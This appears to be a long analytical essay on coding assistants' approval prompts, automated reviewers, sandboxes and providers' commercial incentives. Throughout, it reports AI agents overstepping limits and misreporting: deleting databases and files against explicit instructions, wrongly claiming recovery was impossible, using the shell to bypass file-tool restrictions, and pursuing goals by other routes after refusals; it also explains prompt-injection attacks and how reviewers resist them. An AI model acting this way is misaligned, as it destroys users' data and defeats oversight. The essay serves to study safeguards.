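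In-house use also gives a provider more evidence about how much its safeguards annoy users than about how well they catch dangerous actions. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but had only 52 real out-of-scope actions for measuring misses. Internal use at OpenAI also produced too few dangerous situations, so Trębacz and colleagues added synthetic ones. Engineers notice immediately when a safeguard gets in their way, but they may never encounter the attack or misunderstanding that harms a less expert user.

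### Who pays for the reviewer

On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the extra tokens its reviewer uses, and it planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers. Charging for a safety check gives people a reason to turn it off. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked whether they could disable Auto-review after noticing that it accounted for far more activity than the models they had chosen. The unexplained usage prompted the question, even though the customer may not have paid extra for the reviews.

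The waiver costs Anthropic money, so it is better evidence of commitment than a statement of good intentions. The cost may be small, since Anthropic says the reviewer uses only a small number of extra tokens, and longer sessions make the product more attractive. The waiver also means that the savings from a cheaper reviewer now go to Anthropic instead of to subscribers, who used to pay for the tokens. That gives the company a reason to make review more efficient, but also some reason to do less of it.

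### Commitments in writing

Commercial incentives can change, so a written commitment would be worth having. Microsoft has drafted one for its own MAI models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and opened a six-week public consultation on it on 14 September 2026. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes its rules for agents. Models must never resist shutdown or hide their actions from human auditors. Microsoft expects them to use as few privileges as possible and to show users operations with lasting effects before running them. They need renewed authorisation to continue past an agreed stopping point. Instructions in files, web pages and tool results have no authority by default. If a model can't complete a task without seriously violating the code, it must let the task fail.

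During the clean-up, a model that followed these rules would ignore the README's instruction to post the passwords, and would presumably show the user the deletion before running it. But models may not always follow the draft, which Microsoft describes as a north star that doesn't guarantee how models perform today. The draft also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. GitHub Copilot includes an MAI model, so whether the draft applies to a particular Copilot feature depends on which model is behind it. In September, Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training. It planned to revise it towards the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027.

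Anthropic and OpenAI have published narrower rules that are easier to check. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy with the Codex source code, and Claude Code users can print the full list of their reviewer's default rules. Anthropic has also designed its reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. Users who want to do these things have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Outsiders can check whether the published rules get looser over time, though publishing them doesn't oblige either company to keep them.

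Microsoft's existing terms put much of the responsibility on its customers. Its *AI Code of Conduct* requires customers who build applications with its AI services to put strong technical controls on the actions those applications take. The new draft doesn't change anyone's contractual or legal obligations, so those customers would still have to control their agents even if Microsoft's models followed the draft perfectly.

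## The case that commercial incentives work against them

A provider can want its customers to be safe and still spend too little on protecting them. Safeguards use the provider's computing power and engineering time and make its product less convenient, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have lost files or money. Competition may not correct this, because customers notice a safeguard's interruptions far more than the accidents it prevents.

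### Customers like the assistant that asks less

Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, describes a talk he gave to Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco. The audience cheered when he told them always to use bypass mode, but not when he told them never to use it. He said bypass mode "genuinely feels like a completely different product". With few restrictions on Claude, he had finished three side projects in two days, and had breakfast while it worked on one of them.

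Similarly, by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had approved some shell commands in advance in their settings files, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

These are choices within one product, so they show that people dislike prompts but not that they would leave for a rival. A provider can keep impatient customers by offering bypass mode while leaving the default cautious. New customers, however, judge a product mostly by its default. Willison suspects that many people who see little value in coding agents have never tried bypass mode. If he's right, a cautious default loses potential customers who give up before they find the settings.

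### Longer runs, and 25% more pull requests

An assistant does no billable work while it waits for approval, so customers who pay by the token pay the provider more when it keeps going. For subscribers on a flat fee, a longer run costs the provider money at first, which it recovers only if people upgrade or stay subscribed because they get more done.

Anthropic does promote auto mode partly for long runs, saying in its August announcement that the mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". It doesn't say how much extra revenue it expects. The order of the rollout is also hard to explain simply as an attempt to sell more tokens, because individual and Team subscribers got the new default before API customers, who pay by the token.

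Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode. The figure comes just after the remark about long runs, and Anthropic describes no control group or study design, so it is best read as a sign of what Anthropic is selling.

It doesn't show that auto mode caused the extra output. Suppose heavy users produce ten pull requests a week and light users four, with or without auto mode. If 60% of adopters are heavy users, compared with 35% of everyone else, adopters average 7.6 a week and the others 6.1, a gap of about 25% that auto mode did not cause. The comparison could also mislead if teams switched to auto mode and to a stronger model in the same month. A count of pull requests also leaves out how long colleagues spent reviewing them.

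Anthropic could get a much better answer by turning auto mode on for a random half of new accounts and comparing the two halves, counting people in their original half even if they later changed the setting.

### Whether looser rivals set the pace

If customers compare products by how often they interrupt, one provider's permissive default puts pressure on the rest to interrupt less. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding assistants. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before using their built-in tools to change a file in the project. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor didn't ask, and Cursor also let those tools reach files outside the project.

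Auto mode has since moved Claude Code into the second group for edits to project files. Pressure from rivals with looser permission settings could explain the change, but so could Anthropic's belief in its own test results. Anthropic cites those results and its users' habits as its reasons, and doesn't mention rivals' permission settings.

Any commercial pressure on OpenAI had not been enough to change Codex's default by September, which is a problem for the theory. Weeks after Anthropic's change, Codex still asked a person by default before going online, even though OpenAI had released its own reviewer in April.

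Competition on release dates may matter more than competition on prompts. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that software companies act rationally when they ship early and fix security later, because in many software markets the first product to win a large following keeps it. Coding assistants on Windows look like an example, since Cursor and Claude Code could both run commands there before their makers had a sandbox ready. In the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, someone replied that Cursor had no sandbox for shell commands on Windows yet, and that its Auto-Run setting executes whatever the model generates. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows either, unless the user has installed WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

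### Security that buyers can't see

Suppose two assistants look identical, but one costs $5 a month more to provide because it limits damage better. Buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay the extra $5, so the maker of the safer product has to absorb the cost, drop the protection or lose customers to the cheaper one. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described this problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Anderson's 2001 paper applied the idea to security. A vendor can claim its software is secure, but buyers have little reason to believe it and so won't pay more.

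Buyers of coding assistants have trouble checking how safe the products are. At the time of Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code used about 150 default rules to filter shell commands, and Anthropic hadn't released them. OpenAI had released its 120 rules for Codex, which take up 4,700 lines of code. Few customers will read those, and reading them wouldn't tell them much about how safe Codex is, because the rules match the text of a command and many different commands have the same effect. A filter that blocks the usual delete command, `rm`, can still miss `find -delete` or a line of Python that deletes the same files.

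Buyers don't reliably learn from accidents either. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the affected user knew, the user never noticed the harm. In most of those cases, someone stole passwords or keys.

Published tests could solve the problem, and Anthropic has tried one. It hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and Codex with hidden instructions, and published results in which Claude Code did better. Anthropic presumably paid for the comparison because it thinks security attracts customers, which counts against the lemons argument. But it was paying for a test of its own product. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, so the results may already have been out of date when they were published. Large customers can run their own tests, so the lemons problem is probably worst for individuals and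 small firms.

### Most of the loss falls on someone else

If an assistant deletes a user's photographs during a clean-up, the provider loses at most a customer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the company that made the decision.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in October 2025 and was still in use in June 2026, makes users responsible for "all Actions" the assistant takes on their behalf. Users accept the service at their own risk and agree not to rely on any action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Auto mode, the default, is meant to save users from checking each action, so someone who uses it as Anthropic intends is probably not complying with the terms.

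The same terms cap what Anthropic can owe a user at the greater of six months' fees or $100. If a third party brings a claim over what the assistant did, the user agrees to cover Anthropic's costs. All of this applies only as far as local law allows, and business customers have separate terms.

OpenAI's terms also place responsibility on users. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes them as making users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". When OpenAI launched dots, it added rules that, according to ConductAtlas's summary, require users to give a dot clear instructions, set limits, monitor it and accept liability for its transactions. The monitoring requirement is demanding because the product's main attraction is that it works while its user is away.

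People outside the contract never agreed to its terms. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken containment and hacked other companies, and that the law had no clear answer on who should pay. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in September that liability for autonomous AI was an open question. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, 2026) describes the possible exposure as vast and unknown. A provider's share of the losses is therefore small when an agent deletes an ordinary customer's files, but uncertain when it attacks someone outside the contract.

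### A worked example

Illustrative numbers make it easier to see how much the provider's share matters. Only the two catch rates are measured. In Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%.

Suppose one action in 20,000 does $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10,000 ÷ 20,000, or $0.50 per action.

| Safeguard | Cost per action | Loss prevented per action | Net gain |
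|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | $0.20 of attention | 13.6% × $0.50 = $0.068 | −$0.132 |
| Automated review | $0.01 of computing | 89% × $0.50 = $0.445 | +$0.435 |

The prompt isn't worth having, because it would need to catch 40% of dangerous actions to justify the attention it takes. The review prevents damage worth more than 44 times its cost, so it is clearly worth having.

Now suppose the provider pays for the review but bears only 2% of the losses, with the rest falling on users and third parties. Its own gain from the review is

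2% × $0.445 = $0.0089

which is less than the $0.01 it spends. On this ground alone, it would skip the review.

The answer changes when the provider's share of accident costs reaches $0.01 ÷ $0.445, or about 2.2%. At a 2% share, it bears $200 of each $10,000 accident, about $25 too little. Damage to its reputation could make up the difference if one accident in 1,000 made the news and each story cost the provider $25,000 in lost sales. Liability could also do so if courts made the provider pay in full for one accident in 400. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing interest in a rule that would go much further, making AI companies pay for damage without proof that they were careless.

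The contract alone would leave a user to bear most of a large loss. Under Anthropic's liability cap, someone who pays $20 a month and loses $10,000 could recover at most $120, or 1.2% of the loss, and only if their claim succeeded.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a wrongly blocked action costs the provider $1 by annoying customers, and the reviewer blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, the effective cost of a review rises to about $0.014 and the threshold to about 3.1%. If computing gets cheaper, the threshold falls. A slight change in the provider's share of the losses reversed the decision here because the example sets that share close to the threshold. A provider that expected to bear 10% of the losses would clearly choose to run the review.

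The example also leaves out convenience, which is probably the benefit providers care about most. Replacing a prompt with a review saves the user $0.20 of attention, and a provider can hope to be paid for some of that. But bypass mode saves the same $0.20 and costs nothing to run, so convenience gives a provider a strong reason to remove the prompt but no reason to replace it with a reviewer. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as from customers like Nuro, which refused to let its engineers skip permissions.

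### The damage so far

Nobody knows how often assistants cause real losses, so the 2% and the one in 20,000 are guesses. But many individual cases give some idea of which settings were on and who bore the losses.

Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports run from February 2024 to March 2026. They include 158 of confirmed harm, 49 of working attacks, and 83 of weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage. Among the reports of confirmed harm or working attacks, 42% involved something outside the project folder. Assistants wiped whole drives and destroyed users' iCloud documents. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but these totals partly reflect how many people use each product and how readily they complain, so they don't show which products are safer.

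Automatic approval contributed to just over a quarter of the reports. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. In 77, the assistant could use the shell to get past limits on its file tools, for example by printing a file it wasn't allowed to open. The categories overlap, but people who had switched their protections off clearly don't explain all the reports.

In Zhong and colleagues' data, 23% of the reports that described recovery ended in total loss of the affected data, 17% ended in partial loss, and another 29% needed substantial effort from the user. Roughly seven in ten of these cases therefore left the user with a permanent loss or a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues don't record whether any provider compensated anyone.

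The best-known accident happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out the assistant. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the assistant not to proceed without human approval. It ran the commands anyway, so the freeze was evidently an instruction to the model and not a limit that the computer enforced. Fortune doesn't name any permission setting beyond the freeze.

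Lemkin recovered the data himself, after the assistant had wrongly told him that restoring it wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to refund him "for the trouble" and to investigate, NDTV reported. Replit therefore gave up one customer's fees, while Lemkin lost time and was alarmed. Within days, Masad also announced to Lemkin, who had a large audience, that Replit had started separating test databases from live ones automatically, which protects everyone.

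The September 2026 case went worse for the user. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account. Claude Code needed to refresh a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do it, so the assistant wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied it. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them from the live project. It also destroyed the Git history needed to restore them. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the developer had asked the assistant to leave the original files alone.

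Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* names the permission mode. It may have been auto mode, which had been the default for new sessions on individual plans for about a month, but the developer could have chosen another. The built-in sandbox was available only if the developer had WSL2. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files deleted.

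The developer seems to have borne the whole loss. They admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and neither account mentions compensation from Anthropic. The post drew more than 1,400 replies on Reddit in five days and, according to an automated summary of the thread, most people blamed the developer for neglecting backups. In the worked example, blame like that would keep the provider's share of the loss low.

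The press was harder on the product. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Alex Blake called the case "a terrifying warning about AI agents". Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* can't help sales. Outsiders can't tell whether they cost the provider anything like $25 per accident, counting accidents that never make the news.

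In some less publicised cases, the setting is clearer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user had lost 370 GB of files and projects outside the project folder. Someone else told them that Full Access "does not mean what you would expect". One request in the thread is for a strict boundary around the project by default, which Codex's default sandbox is meant to provide and Full Access removes. Other requests, for a preview before large deletions and for deleted files to go to the Recycle Bin, would help even in Full Access.

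### Safeguards that nobody forces on providers

Defenders of the providers can reply that the companies do spend money on safety. If Anthropic had followed the worked example, it would have moved people from prompts to bypass mode and saved the cost of a reviewer. Instead, it now pays for the reviews on most subscriptions. It also hired 1,053 testers to measure how well its own prompts worked, and published the share of dangerous commands that its reviewer missed.

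Anthropic also keeps adding checks, apparently without any regulator ordering it to. The reviewer now sees what unsaved work a Git command could discard before the command runs, and it checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. In one internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch.

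The reply refutes the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which a provider skips every safeguard that mostly benefits other people. Providers evidently benefit from these safeguards too, whether through sales, reputation, protection for their own systems or the satisfaction of doing the job properly.

Existing safeguards are weaker evidence that providers will act for safety alone than they seem, because most of the examples also make the product more convenient or follow a public failure. Anthropic's reviewer lets Claude run for longer, and Replit separated its databases after Lemkin's posts had spread. Safeguards that add little convenience and did not follow a public failure are better evidence, and the record on those is mixed. OpenAI leaves Codex's network access off by default, even though this leads to more prompts and irritates users every day, while Anthropic leaves users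 to set up Claude Code's sandbox themselves.

Undo may offer a cleaner test of providers' incentives. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, their file system that holds back changes until the user approves them, on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The assistants noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes in the other three for the user to decide. On 112 routine tasks, it matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions, so providers can't cite friction as a reason to leave out such a safeguard. YoloFS runs only on Linux so far and was published in September 2026, so its absence from today's defaults proves nothing yet. If providers still haven't built something similar in a couple of years, the most likely explanation will be that users, not providers, bear the loss when files are destroyed.

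## Whether approval prompts protect users

Defenders and critics of the new defaults disagree first about what users lost when they stopped seeing approval prompts. If people were approving nearly everything without looking, they lost nothing. Anthropic largely accepts this view, but when it announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it still advised people to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

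### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%. It argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession undoes most of the argument. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous:

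| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Two users can approve the same share of requests even if one approves none of the harmful ones (a miss rate of 0%) and the other approves all of them (a miss rate of 100%). The second user might be refusing commands that were safe but not what they wanted.

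A 97% approval rate proves that people are approving too many requests only if more than 3% deserve refusal. That depends on the standard for refusal. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 calls (20%) went beyond what the user had already agreed to. In one session, the assistant was working in one project and deleted a folder in another. If users should refuse every call like that, someone who refuses 3% of requests can catch at most 15% of the calls they should refuse.

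But users would presumably have approved many of those 291 calls if asked. When the researchers replayed the sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it denied only seven calls, or about 0.5%. If those seven were the only ones worth refusing, a user who approves 97% of calls could still be refusing every call that should be refused.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown careless, but newer models may also make fewer bad requests, or the users who disliked prompts most may have moved to auto mode and dropped out of the figures.

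Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with what happens when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. Perhaps they do, but a plan also contains many decisions. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one decision, and a plan contains 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is

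1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

so the same level of scrutiny could produce both figures. Real objections are unlikely to be independent, and people often reject a plan just to get a better one. Still, the gap isn't good evidence that they have stopped reading prompts.

People also seem to object to different things in plans and in commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan is a good place to spot a misunderstanding. Rejecting plans shows that people are willing to say no to an assistant, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

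### One dangerous command each

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by showing 1,053 paid testers a request they should refuse. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran in either case.

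Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when testers had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. Late in a session, the testers refused 5% of clearly dangerous commands, barely more than the roughly 3% of all prompts, including harmless ones, that real Claude Code users refuse. It would help to know how often the testers refused harmless prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report that.

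The biggest weakness is that the testers had none of their own files at risk. A programmer whose own photographs are in the folder has more reason to read a deletion command than a paid tester working in somebody else's test project. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some testers may have read the command, understood it and reasonably decided that it couldn't hurt anyone. But knowing they were being evaluated may also have made them more careful than usual.

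Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether about one person in seven reads every prompt and catches nearly everything, or everyone is equally inattentive and catches about one dangerous command in seven. In the first case, prompts protect a minority very well, and a new default chosen for the average user would take that protection away from them. Showing each tester five or six dangerous commands over several days would have distinguished the two cases, though testers might have realized what was being tested.

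The fall from 17% to 5% has a similar problem, because it compares different people. If the vendor timed the swap at random, fatigue is the natural explanation. If not, the testers who got through 50 prompts before the swap may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor timed the swap, or how many testers saw the command that late.

Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it benefited from a low human score. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but the announcement doesn't list the commands or show the prompts as testers saw them. Independent researchers should repeat the study, which would be fairly cheap.

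Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that Claude Code's prompts, as Anthropic designed them, gave most people little protection during long sessions. Real stakes would have to make people almost four times as vigilant for them to catch even half of the dangerous commands. The study doesn't show that the prompts gave no protection, and some of the 52 real out-of-scope actions in Anthropic's own test set come from sessions in which an employee looked at a prompt and refused it.

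### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts are slightly more favorable to prompts. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). 77% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

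If that last answer is accurate, prompts could work well despite a high approval rate, because people would be saving their attention for the requests that matter. Anthropic's testers don't seem to have done this, since 86% of them approved a clearly dangerous command, the sort of request that practitioners say they stop to check. The difference may come from the artificial setting, or from people overestimating how careful they are.

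A third of the practitioners admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person said there was no way to go through them all. Others blamed deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver something and decided, "I'm not going to read anything". Time pressure is a separate problem from fatigue because it can make someone careless with even the first prompt of the day.

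Refusing a request stops one tool call, but the assistant may still pursue the same goal by other means. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they thought they had set.

Wu and colleagues asked whether people who are careful in general are also careful with approval prompts. About half of their 203 developers said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful reviewers. This difference could be due to chance.

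The 61% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven kinds of action without checking closely. For each kind of action, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. But it is harder to defend letting an agent read sensitive files that way, as about one in five of the developers surveyed often did.

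Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than others, for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings don't show that knowledge makes people careless, and some of these developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of the whole sample said they do. But the findings give providers reason to doubt that educating users will make approval prompts more effective.

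Inspecting diffs, which show the lines of code an agent has changed, was more promising. Developers who did this were less likely to approve actions without close review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

These answers are all self-reports from volunteers, and neither survey measured how people's responses change as prompts accumulate during a session. Wu and colleagues leave that as a hypothesis for others to test. The closest evidence on behaviour over time comes from a related task, reviewing code changes that agents submit to shared projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who reviewed such changes repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.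 That looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often one sees it. But the agents' code may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe to accept.

### Phones and browsers

People were ignoring security prompts long before there were AI assistants. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined the permission screens that Android phones showed when someone installed an app. Few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, according to a summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). *Alice in Warningland*, a large field study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt (2013), found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

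The second finding rules out the simplest explanation of the first, that people will click through anything. The Android screen appeared whenever someone installed an app, safe or not, and listed technical permissions when the user just wanted the app. A browser warning appears only when the browser has detected a possible problem, and can describe it. Claude Code's old default was much closer to the Android screen, since it required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's testers may therefore have shown only that people ignore that kind of prompt, and a provider could still try a better one.

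### Clearer prompts

Even a careful reader could not tell from some prompts whether the action is safe. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an assistant asking to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. The deletion command in the clean-up example has the same problem.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the assistant copies the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt describing only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

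They recruited 80 volunteers and gave 20 of them each version of the prompt. Everyone answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
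| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version showed that the attachment came from the raw invoice data and would go to the auditor, with the user's original instruction on the same screen. People with this version approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the short description. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell further, from 39 to 29 out of 120, when those facts were arranged this way, but that difference could be chance because each group had so few people.

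The experiment's conditions also favored prompts more than everyday use does. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants reason to stay alert, and 12 decisions are too few to cause fatigue. The clearest version of the prompt also depends on software correctly tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software missed seven of 120 violations and gave no conclusive result on six more.

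Clearer descriptions also take longer to read. If these results held for the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, replacing the short description with the clearest version would stop about three more dangerous actions. The user would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend almost five extra hours reading. Few people would put up with that, and those who tried would probably start skimming.

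If the assistant instead asks about only 50 of the 1,000 actions, including all 10 dangerous ones, the clearer prompt still stops three more of the dangerous actions. It now adds only 14 minutes and leads users to wrongly refuse about two more actions. On these numbers, clearer prompts are worth using only if the assistant shows them rarely.

### Rarer prompts

Developers seem to want something like approval prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

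There is little direct evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful, and some evidence suggests the opposite. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 18 prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions, while people who answered 10 prompts containing the same overreaching actions approved 46%. But 18 is far fewer prompts than a day of coding produces, so we can't infer from this what would happen if a provider cut hundreds of prompts to a handful.

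Li, Khabra and colleagues tried to reduce prompts by letting people grant narrower permissions that last. Their system, ConLeash, might offer to let an assistant search one project folder from then on. Later searches in that folder run without a prompt, but a search elsewhere triggers a new one. In a trial with 16 people, ConLeash made prompts unnecessary for 42% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 preferred it to ordinary prompts. Before the trial, only three had said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

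That habit is less dangerous when "always" covers only one folder. When the researchers replayed the 50 real work sessions, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond earlier consent, or between five and six per session. They don't report how often people refused a dangerous request once ConLeash showed it to them, so although the trial shows that people like less frequent prompts, it doesn't show that they answer them better.

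The way a warning appears also matters. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people whose assistants had been turned against them. With only a static notice, 8.6% noticed something wrong. That rose to 20% with a constant reminder and to only 25% with an alert that interrupted them.

None of these experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary work in which prompts were rare and clear and the requested actions were almost always harmless. A provider would have to design for these conditions, in which someone who has approved every request for a month may not be ready to refuse a dangerous one. To keep prompts rare, the provider also needs a way to choose which actions require approval, such as fixed rules, a sandbox or a second model. If that filter lets a dangerous action through without a prompt, the user has no chance to refuse it.

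## Whether automated review and sandboxes protect them better

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, a second model decides which actions can run without a person's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their reviewers stop around nine in ten dangerous actions. Outside researchers found that reviewers in the same products approve most out-of-scope actions when the user hasn't said what is off limits. A sandbox is more predictable than a person or a model, but it protects only what is outside it.

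### How Claude Code's reviewer reaches a verdict

Suppose the reviewing model has to decide whether to allow the clean-up command, `find . -mtime +90 -delete`. According to Anthropic's documentation, it receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the command, and the earlier tool calls apart from simple lookups, but not the results of those calls. It can compare "clean up the old files in this project" with a command that deletes files by age, but without a list of the files, it can't detect that last year's photographs are among them.

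Anthropic deliberately withholds Claude's messages and tool results from the reviewer, because Claude might talk it into approving something and injected instructions arrive through tool results. If Claude follows an instruction in a README to post the project's passwords somewhere, the reviewer doesn't see the README. It sees only a request to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it. When Anthropic tried including both Claude's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

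The reviewer first decides whether to block, without reasoning and with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before giving a final verdict. This second step can overturn blocks but not add them, so in Anthropic's tests it reduced false blocks but increased misses. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

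When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude gets an instruction not to work around the block. The user can open a list of recent blocks and approve one for another try. If repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, approving the prompted action turns auto mode on again, so a user can restore automated review with one reflexive click.

A few actions skip the reviewer. For example, if Claude tries to delete the user's home folder with `rm`, the usual delete command, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so it wouldn't catch the same deletion done with `find`.

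Claude can also hand part of a job to another agent, which treats Claude's instructions as if they came from the user, so something the user never asked for could look authorised. To prevent this, the reviewer checks the assignment before the agent starts, each action that needs review, and the finished work. If it finds a problem at the end, Claude still gets the agent's report, with a warning attached.

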